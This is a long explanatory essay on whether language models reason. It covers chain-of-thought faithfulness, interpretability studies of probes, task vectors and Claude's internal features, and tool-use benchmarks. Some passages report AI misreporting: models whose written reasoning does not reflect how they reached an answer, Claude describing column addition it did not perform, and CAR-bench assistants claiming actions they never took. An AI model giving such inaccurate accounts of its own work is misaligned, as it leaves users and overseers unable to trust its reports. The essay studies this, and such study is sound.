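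Whether a model needs its written steps therefore depends on both the problem and the model. As models get better at solving problems in one pass, they may need less of their written reasoning, and readers will have less reason to trust it. The steps a model does need don't have to be readable. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained only by reinforcement learning, tended to mix English and Chinese. DeepSeek added further training to produce the more readable R1.

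### Retrieval or reasoning?

Kambhampati thinks that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, a model has absorbed a vast number of worked solutions and combines pieces of them into a plausible result. The text it writes before answering makes what follows more likely to resemble those solutions. He compares this to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where related words may work better than unrelated ones but don't have to form an argument.

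The hypothesis accounts for the results with the swapped maze logs and the dots. It also fits the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and so supply many examples of correct solutions. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a model's "aha" needn't mark a sudden insight, as it would in a person, because the only change before the model's next pass is one more word in the text. That is true, but if writing "wait" or "aha" makes a model more likely to go back and correct a mistake, the word serves some of the same purpose as it does in a person's notes.

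Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI believes the model behind the May 2026 proof reasoned as a human would, and he told Quanta Magazine that anyone could see this by reading its chain of thought. But OpenAI released only a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original text would not have settled whether he is right, because Arcuschin and colleagues found many cases where a model's reasoning looked sound but its answer to the reversed question contradicted it.

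A better test is to edit the steps and check whether the model gives the answer that follows from the edit. In the game with five cups, suppose a model has correctly written E B D A C, and the last swap exchanges positions 2 and 4. A researcher changes the line to B E D A C and lets the model continue. The model should answer B A D E C if it uses the edited line, or E A D B C if it uses the original list of swaps, in which case the written steps did not produce the answer. Zhao and colleagues measured whether altered numbers made the original answer less likely. This is a weaker test, because altered numbers could disrupt the model's output even if the model does not calculate with them.

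If a model's answer changed to match edits to its written steps, that would show that the content of the steps matters, but the model could still have learned each type of step from examples. To separate retrieval from a general procedure, researchers would need to repeat the test with invented rules and at lengths well beyond the training examples. A model that relies on approximate retrieval should make more errors as the material becomes less familiar, even if each step stays equally simple, while a model that applies a procedure should make about as many errors per step as before.

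The evidence so far is mixed. The preference for likely answers that McCoy and colleagues found in o1-preview suggests retrieval, while three models' perfect scores on games of 1,000 room swaps suggest that they followed a procedure. Outside researchers can't easily run the editing test on the leading models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't reveal their models' raw reasoning, though the companies could run it themselves.

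## What happens inside a model during a task?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, so researchers also examine the network directly. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a vector, and these vectors are the network's activity. Anyone with a copy of the model can print the vectors, but the numbers have no labels showing what they represent.

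### Reading activity and changing it

Researchers train a probe, a small formula that estimates some fact from a network's activity, then test it on new text. In a well-known example, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and turn over their opponent's. They didn't show the network a board or the rules. It learned to suggest legal moves, and a probe could estimate from its activity which squares were black, white or empty.

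This doesn't show that the network used the board to choose its moves, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Dai and Fan, for example, could read a rising count from the early layers of models that then gave the wrong total. A powerful probe might also work out part of the board itself if the network stores the moves, because the moves are enough to reconstruct it.

In an intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes too. Li and colleagues edited the activity to match a slightly different board, without changing the list of moves. The network then produced moves that suited the altered board. The edit would not have had this effect if the representation were a by-product that the network did not use.

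Li's probes worked much better when they were non-linear, meaning that they could do more than multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. Nanda and colleagues found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. Let s be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour is then

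colour = s × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can read s, but it can't multiply s by t. Once the researchers looked for "mine" and "yours", a linear probe was enough, and they could control the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors.

### How a model represents which task it has

Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, dark →", a capable model answers "light" without being told to give opposites. By the last arrow, the network must have extracted some information about the task from the examples.

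Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a single vector often holds what it worked out. They took the activity at the final arrow and put it into the processing of a prompt that had no examples. In the antonym case, the second prompt might be just "fast →", and the transplanted vector would make the model answer "slow". If S is the set of examples and x is the new word, the model's answer is approximately

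answer = f(x, θ(S))

where θ(S) is the task vector. The model needs nothing else from the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar information to a small number of attention heads. Their test can be worked through with the same antonyms:

1. Run many correct antonym prompts and record each head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers, giving "hot → late, tall → cold, early → short". The words are the same, but the pairs no longer have anything in common, so the model does badly.
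3. In a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. If the right antonym becomes more probable, that head carries information about the task.
4. Add up the average outputs of the best heads. The sum is the function vector.

When the researchers added a function vector to the model's activity on an unrelated prompt, the model often performed the vector's task, even when the prompt was ordinary prose that didn't resemble a list of pairs. To some extent, they could also add two function vectors to make the model perform a more complex task.

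Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about the possible answers, but that this information alone was not enough to reproduce the vectors. This suggests that a function vector does more than make a certain kind of word, such as adjectives, more likely.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a better test, which Anthropic ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model from 2024. The researchers built a more readable copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace many of the network's own units. A feature is often active on texts with a shared meaning, such as texts about Texas. The researchers used the copy to form a hypothesis about how Claude reached an answer, then tested it by changing activity inside the original model.

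Researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, a group of antonym features was active in the middle layers just before the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features and switched on synonym features found with an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Synonyms and antonyms of "small" are much the same kind of word, so the features must have represented the relation between question and answer. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer.

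Researchers had to make the synonym features six times as active as normal, which put the network in an unnatural state. The experiment still shows that Claude represents the operation, the word and the language separately enough for researchers to change one and keep the others.

Later studies suggest that task vectors are less like a standing instruction than they first seemed. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that vectors which transfer to other prompts tend to appear only at key positions, such as the colon just before an answer. The same researchers could not get function vectors to work in Google's Gemma 3 models. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, it may be more like a blend of those examples than a general rule. Either way, an operation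 such as "give the opposite" is only a small part of a task model.

### Intermediate facts and planned rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

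When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it continue with something other than a capital. These results are what one would expect if Claude first identified the state as Texas and then named its capital. But the researchers also found that Claude used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside these two steps.

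"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports evidence that Claude plans rhymes in advance. In one couplet, a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and Claude's second line ends with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find no planning, because a model that writes one word at a time could compose a line freely and look for a rhyme when it reached the end.

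Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed both the ending of the next line and the words leading up to it. The same change at any other position had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers switched on either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the second line changed from one about its flawless responses to "who tried to be helpful and green".

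This is direct evidence that a next-word predictor can choose a word in advance and write towards it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan or the readable copy lacks features for some of the words. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning mechanisms similar to Claude's. Planning a rhyme one line ahead is still a modest goal, and it is little evidence of whether a model could keep to a goal throughout a long task.

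### Symbols made of numbers

Many cognitive scientists have argued that abstract reasoning requires symbols, which are distinct units that a system can combine according to rules. Neural networks seemed to lack symbols because they contain only continuous numbers.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to symbols in Llama3-70B, an open model. If a prompt contains the groups "ko ba ko" and "ti mu ti", followed by "la fe", the next syllable should be "la". Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that handle such rules in turn. Heads in the early layers replace each item with a variable, so that both complete groups become A B A. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables and predict A. Heads in later layers look up what A stands for in the current group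 and return "la". The middle step works on the variables, so it doesn't matter whether the model has seen the syllables before.

The best-known evidence from 2026 comes from a group led by R. Thomas McCoy of Yale, who also led the study of shift ciphers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how a vector can record order. If a network simply added up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it couldn't tell who was chasing whom. One solution is to multiply each item by a vector for its role before adding. Let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be [1, 0] and [0, 1]:

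CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

AC = 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3]

The general formula is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where f is the vector for an item, r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, which is why the pattern isn't obvious in the raw numbers.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to seven language models and studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b most closely. They tested it on arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what short programs would return and transforming sentences in three ways. For each task, they replaced the model's activity for the input, at every layer, with the vectors that the formula produced. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of what the model achieved without the replacement.

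They then edited individual parts. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model continued as if the economists had been polite. Moving adjectives worked 98 per cent of the time. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

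A network could produce these results by learning a separate vector for every pairing, such as "cats as subject". To check, the researchers refitted the formula without certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, then tested it on them. If the network stored pairings separately, the remaining pairings would give no information about the missing ones. The best strategy would then be to match the leftover items to the leftover places at random, which is right once in n! attempts for n items, or one time in six for three. The formula did substantially better than this for nearly every network. In gpt-oss-20b, it failed to do so only on arithmetic.

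The structure is imprecise even where it works. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from gpt-oss's activity at the full stop. It reconstructed 71 per cent of them exactly when given the model's real activity, and 96 per cent when given the formula's cleaner version. They conclude that such models are "approximately but not exactly symbolic". In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (October 2026), McCoy compares this to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a pattern only when the viewer steps back.

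The researchers chose the roles themselves and used simple, repetitive problems, so they haven't shown that a model organises an open-ended task in this way. Their formula describes what the activity contains but doesn't explain how the network produces it. A structured representation also doesn't guarantee flexible behaviour. McCoy and colleagues note that earlier networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may build well-structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data, which would leave it brittle with new ones.

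### Arithmetic by partial rules

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using different sets of features, rather than working column by column and carrying the 1 as people learn to do at school. One set estimates the size of the answer, in this case "near 92". Another set works like a memorised table for last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

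When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But its activity showed the same estimate and table as before. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned a different way of adding during training.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already described such methods as a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic makes some answers more likely, but none solves the problem alone. For example, one unit in that study favoured both results between 4 and 6 and results with the digit pattern 005.

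Partial rules may help explain the old failures in base nine, where the same table of last digits gives wrong answers. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have traced GPT-4's calculations. The method also lacks a carrying step that someone could repeat for numbers of any length.

Claude's partial rules are more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. The same feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude changed the year to 1998. Claude had to detect the addition problem in the citation before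 it could apply the feature there.

### A taxi with a map

The best-known evidence that a model can predict well despite having a bad world model comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW NE". The most accurate network, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99 per cent of the time.

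Vafa and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the map implied by the network's routes, adding nonexistent streets only when no real street could account for a turn. The reconstructed map was a tangle that included streets with physically impossible orientations. To test whether the network had a good map but made occasional mistakes, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The map they reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. The network's routes also got much worse when the researchers forced the taxi off course three quarters of the time. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

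In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the network trained on random walks. Their probes identified 99.6 per cent of its intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To check that the network used the map, they edited its activity so that the taxi's recorded position was next to the destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network made the turn that would reach the destination from there in at least one case. To test the map's streets, they set the recorded position to an intersection, gave the network a turn and checked which intersections became most active next. The correct intersection was the most active for 76.6 per cent of streets and among the five most active for 93.3 per cent.

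The network had trouble keeping track of the taxi's position. It has to represent 4,516 intersections in vectors of 1,600 numbers, and it packs most of the information into a much smaller space, so the representations overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, an intersection with an overlapping representation can replace it, and the network then makes a turn that is legal there but may not be legal at the true position. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

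Vafa's tests created the conditions in which the signal weakens. Typical test journeys began 32 moves from their destination in a direct line, while training journeys began only 9 moves away. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent of the long journeys, and on 25.6 per cent when the researchers kept forcing it off course. Beckmann and colleagues sorted nearly all the illegal turns on the long journeys into four kinds of failure. Clearing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the kind of failure.

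Vafa and colleagues had controlled for random mistakes, but these mistakes were systematic, so the researchers had controlled for the wrong alternative explanation, as happened with Clever Hans.

The taxi network also shows that a text predictor can have a task model. It represents the taxi's position and the direction of the destination, and a separate feature determines when the taxi stops. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the directional signal, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Within its very small world, the network therefore represents and uses the goal, the present state and roughly what remains to be done.

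### Planets without gravity

Vafa's group ran a similar test with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model to predict orbits, which it did very accurately. Newton explained these orbits by a force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, the researchers gave it a small amount of information about forces and examined how it extrapolated. Someone who understood gravity would need only a few examples, but the forces the model predicted fitted a nonsensical formula. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, notes that the law did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data and that the reason was unclear.

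The follow-up's title suggests comparing the orbit model to Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them. We would still say that Kepler had a model of the solar system. The orbit model had to predict positions, and a description of the paths is enough for that, but it lacked the more general knowledge that would carry over to other questions. Vafa's group found that models that did better on tests of this knowledge also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the same laws.

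### Structure and patchwork in one network

Training rewards a network for predicting the right token, regardless of how it does so. If linking Dallas directly to Austin and first identifying Texas both help, training can strengthen both methods. It doesn't push the network to replace partial rules that already give the right sums, or to find the law of gravity when predicting the paths is enough. A network will therefore tend to develop structure where that improves its predictions, and use makeshift methods where they work just as well.

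The balance between simple statistics and symbolic mechanisms can shift during training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes small networks that learned abstract patterns from scratch. Those trained with few rules and a small vocabulary relied on simple statistics at first and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training.

A single ability can also have both structured and patchwork parts. The taxi network has a good internal map but doesn't reliably track its position on it. Claude adds numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact table of last digits. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant knowledge or an accurate internal map, because it may not use them reliably. It is often more useful to ask which parts of a world model it has, and under what conditions they fail,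 than whether it "really" has one.

Researchers can explain what happens inside small networks and in selected examples, but not inside a whole commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. McCoy's group needed more than 3,000 hours of processor time to study one fairly small model on six tasks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that the company needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted a year earlier, Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar move away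 from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Such work is increasingly needed because models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without working through them in its chain of thought.

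## Do models know when and how to use a tool?

A model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, but it has to write out every tool call because other software runs it. This leaves a record of what the model chose to do, which researchers can compare with what the task required.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's chat assistant on Wednesday 9 December 2026 and asks to move her flight to Lisbon to Sunday. The harness has already given the model a list of tools. One entry has the name "find_flights", with a note that it lists the flights between two airports on a date in year-month-day form. The model outputs a call:

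find_flights(from="LHR", to="LIS", date="2026-12-13")

The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text. The result lists two flights, one for an extra £85 and a cheaper one with no seats left. The model could now offer the customer the available flight, look up the rules for her ticket, or call another tool that changes the booking and charges her card.

| Step | What the model has to judge | Typical failure |
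|---|---|---|
| Reading the descriptions | What each tool can and can't do | Picking a similar tool, or inventing one |
| Choosing to call | Whether it needs outside help | Guessing from memory, or calling needlessly |
| Filling in the arguments | Which details go where, and in what form | Wrong date format, missing booking code |
| Reading the result | Whether it is complete and plausible | Offering the flight with no seats |
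| Deciding what to do next | Whether the job is finished | Stopping early, or acting without permission |

A model can give every tool call the correct arguments and still fail the customer, for example by charging her card before she has agreed to the price.

### From Toolformer to company rules

In 2023, researchers at Meta trained a model called Toolformer to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and the researchers ran them and kept only those whose results made the next words easier for the model to predict. For example, in the sentence "400 of the 1,400 candidates, or 29 per cent, passed", a calculator's result just before "29" makes that number much easier to predict, so the call stays. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls, and nobody had to label where a tool would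 be useful.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), provided a standard test of whether a model chooses the right function and gives it valid arguments. Leading models did well on single calls but still had difficulty with memory, decisions in changing circumstances and long tasks.

*τ-bench* (2024) added a simulated customer and a written company policy. One language model plays the customer, who has a goal such as cancelling a flight. The model being tested talks to the customer and calls the company's tools, and it must follow the policy. It passes if the company's database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the right information. The test's developers at Sierra have extended it twice, in versions that Barres, one of the developers, dates to June 2025 and March 2026.

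The third version includes a bank, which *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes. The assistant starts with 14 tools and has to find up to 51 others, which appear only in the bank's 698 internal documents. An average task requires about 19 of those documents and 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a card, but because of the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions, the assistant has to cancel it instead.

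The best model in March, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 per cent of the banking tasks. Even when the researchers gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was 39.7 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.5, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules rather than finding them. Sierra later estimated the room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37 per cent. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max now leads with 51.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 (50.7) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5).

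Models do much better at collecting information from real services. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools, from programs such as Notion, GitHub and Google Maps. Each task comes with 10 to 25 tools, including several plausible ones that the task doesn't require. The best model in February, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3 per cent of the tasks. Scale AI, which runs the test, now lists Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8. Some of this rise comes from April changes to the scoring and the limit on calls, since Opus 4.5's own score rose to 69.8 per cent.

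These tasks usually take three to six calls and have one correct answer, while the bank's assistant has to change accounts under rules that interact. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap between 88 and 51 per cent suggests that making the calls is no longer the main difficulty.

In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had models build a customer-service agent and its tools from a business's records and from conversations with a simulated client. Agents built by Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, passed 23.9 per cent of the test conversations, compared with 82.2 per cent for reference agents written by experts. The models searched the records for keywords instead of reading them, asked the client almost nothing and tended to keep the first design that ran.

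Scores on the older airline and retail tasks may not be fully reliable. Models have seen these public tasks, so Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues replaced every policy value in them. According to *J-tau* (2026), τ-bench also still contains tasks that are impossible or have no single right outcome, and its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are.

### Succeeding every time

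An assistant that handles a refund correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday isn't much use to an airline. τ-bench therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The overall score is the average across tasks. For example, five attempts form ten pairs. If four of the five succeeded, six of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6.

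If each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success, eight independent attempts all succeed about 17 per cent of the time (0.8⁸). At least one of the eight will almost certainly succeed, which is enough for someone who can check the answers, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. A customer gets only one attempt and usually can't check it.

The 17 per cent figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solved 80 per cent of the tasks and never solved the others, its pass^8 would be 80 per cent. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o on the airline tasks that fall between these extremes.

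| Attempts that must all succeed | Measured (%) | Expected if all tasks were equally hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 23.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o completed about a fifth of the tasks on every attempt, and much of the rest of its score came from tasks it completed only sometimes. Errors in the answer key or in the customer's instructions also lowered its results. On the tasks without these errors, it succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts and completed 32 per cent of them all five times. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard uses only a corrected set of tasks and scores consistency separately from accuracy.

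Consistency matters for judging understanding because the customer's goal and the database are the same in every attempt, and only the wording of the conversation and the random choice of tokens vary. Someone who understands a refund rule will apply it however the customer phrases the request. A model that applies it in three conversations out of five may depend on the phrasing, or it may just make occasional slips, as people do.

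Models are also inconsistent on the newer banking test. The best score for a single attempt was 25.5 per cent, but no model completed more than 13.4 per cent of the tasks in all four attempts.

### Needing a tool and calling one

When Claude Opus 4.5 still led its leaderboard, Scale AI sorted the failures of all the models it had tested by type. On average, models called no tool in 36.0 per cent of their failures, stopped early in 25.8 per cent, gave a tool the wrong arguments in 14.2 per cent, and drew the wrong conclusion from correct steps in 8.5 per cent.

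When a model fails to call a tool it needs, it may not have recognized the need, or it may have recognized it and still not acted. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to distinguish these two cases. Earlier studies had people or a strong model decide which questions required a tool, but a sum that one model always gets right may be too hard for another. Cheng and colleagues instead asked each model every question ten times without tools. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it got any of the ten answers wrong.

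The researchers then offered four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 factual questions. For each kind of question, the table shows the percentage on which each model's decision whether to use the tool didn't match its need for it.

| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Facts: needed, not called | Facts: called, not needed |
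|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

The models either used a tool they didn't need or failed to use one they did need on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator for 25 per cent of the problems it couldn't reliably solve and 31 per cent of those it could, which is worse than if it had ignored difficulty.

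To test whether the models internally represented the need for a tool, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate that need from the network's activity just before the answer. In the two models they traced in detail, most mismatches between need and action occurred when the probe estimated the need correctly but the model did the opposite. They call this a knowing-doing gap. When software forced or blocked tool calls according to the probe, mismatches fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent on new arithmetic problems for Qwen3-8B, and from 28.7 to 15.9 per cent on new factual questions for Llama-3.1-8B.

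I think "knowing" is too strong a word. Longer sums are harder, so a probe could estimate the need for a tool partly from length, even if the network never uses that information. The probe worked less well on factual questions, whose wording gives little sign of how hard they are. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about recognition is only correlational. When they asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the answers were unreliable, and Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need one for any of the factual questions.

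The experiment shows that these networks contain usable information about their own likely errors, but that this information has little influence on whether they call a tool. In the last layer, the direction that marks the need for a tool and the direction that marks a tool call were almost perpendicular, as one would expect of two unrelated directions. The same was true of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Only the companies that make the leading closed models can run this test on them.

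Failing to call a tool when it's needed is much worse than calling it unnecessarily. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches were unnecessary calls, which are like a person checking 34 × 75 on a calculator to be careful. Llama-3.2-3B tended to answer without calling the tool, even on sums it often gets wrong.

Needless tool calls are a bigger problem in long tasks. In the banking test, GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 when both could search the documents with typed commands, but it ran 2.3 times as many commands and took about nine times as long. Shi, Zytek and colleagues found that some models settled on an early guess about what the customer meant, or switched between unfocused searches, when they could have asked the customer.

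### Missing tools and faulty results

Models also claim abilities they don't have. CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants, includes tasks for which the assistant lacks a necessary tool or piece of information, so the right response is to say that it can't help. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded three times out of three on 80 per cent of the ordinary tasks but on only 48 per cent of the tasks with something missing. A model can fail these by inventing a tool, inventing the missing information or saying it has done something it hasn't.

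A tool can return an accurate answer that still misleads the model. In one MCP-Atlas task, a user asked which of the company's advertising campaigns had the highest engagement. GLM 4.5 searched a data store that covered only construction companies, and reported that it couldn't find any campaigns. GPT-5 found them in the user's Notion database and identified three that were tied for first.

Tools can also return false information. In some τ^τ-Bench tasks, the business's software saves a change and then reports that the request timed out. An agent that accepts the error message will try again and may refund a customer twice, while a careful one would first check whether the refund had gone through. The model that builds the agent has to write code that allows for such faults. The benchmark's overall score doesn't show how often models fail to do this, because it also reflects every other difficulty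 in the tasks. The evidence on whether models question what their tools return is therefore much weaker than the evidence on whether they call tools.

### When tools help and when they hurt

A tool should help most when it supplies something the model lacks. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* On questions about events, such as how many battles took place in a war, GPT-4o answered 47.5 per cent correctly on its own and 67.5 per cent with a plan and tools. The average time per question rose from about 8 seconds to 317.

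These percentages cover only 40 questions, so GPT-4o went from 19 right answers to 27. The researchers had also used half of those questions to adjust their prompts. GPT-4o-mini gained most from a plain Wikipedia search and did worse with tools that required formal database queries, presumably because it made more mistakes using them.

The models also wrote replies to Reddit users who had invited others to change their minds. Searching the web took much longer and did not consistently improve scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 per cent in about six seconds without any tools. But a reply counted as correct if it shared enough words with one a person had written, so a reply with new facts from a search could fail even if it was more persuasive. The result is therefore poor evidence that searching makes arguments worse.

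### A thousand digits from five

A tool can also give a model memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied networks such as Mamba, which compress all earlier text into a memory of fixed size, whereas transformers can access the text itself.

A fixed memory limits how many different answers a network can give. A network with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, and what it writes after reading a question depends only on its state. The sum of two four-digit numbers can take 17,999 values, so the network can't get them all right. A larger memory only moves the limit to longer numbers. Malach and colleagues proved that neither writing out intermediate steps nor making a single tool call removes the limit, because the network must still produce the whole answer from its fixed memory afterwards.

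Repeated calls do remove the limit. The researchers gave the networks a tool with pointers that could move one place left or right along the text and read what was there. A network could then add two long numbers by fetching one pair of digits at a time and writing each digit of the answer, storing little more than the carried 1.

After training on numbers with up to five digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers trained on the same examples failed on much longer sums. The gain was modest in the Tower of Hanoi, where the best of ten Mamba networks trained on up to eight disks solved 49 per cent of the 12-disk puzzles.

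A network that had only memorised sums couldn't have done the 1,000-digit additions, so Mamba must have learned a procedure that it could repeat. But it didn't discover the procedure itself, because the researchers had written out every pointer movement in the training examples. The proof also assumes suitable examples for each task. Mamba resembles a traditional machine that follows instructions exactly, except that it learned them from examples.

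### Does a tool show understanding or replace it?

We should judge a model's tool use by the parts of the work that the tool doesn't do. An accountant who adds up a column in a spreadsheet still has to understand the accounts, because she chooses which figures to add and should notice if the total is ten times last year's. A correct total is no evidence that she can add, since the spreadsheet did the arithmetic.

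Those parts can be most of the job. In March, models in the banking test still failed most of the tasks even when they were given all the right documents and tools that could make every necessary change. Likewise, GPT-5-mini still failed with the help of a planning program when it had described the Sokoban corridor wrongly.

Tools can also separate knowing a method from carrying it out. When a model writes a short program for the Tower of Hanoi, it states the method and a computer makes the moves. Mamba carried out a long addition, but people had supplied the method. Neither result alone shows that a system could both find a method and follow it.

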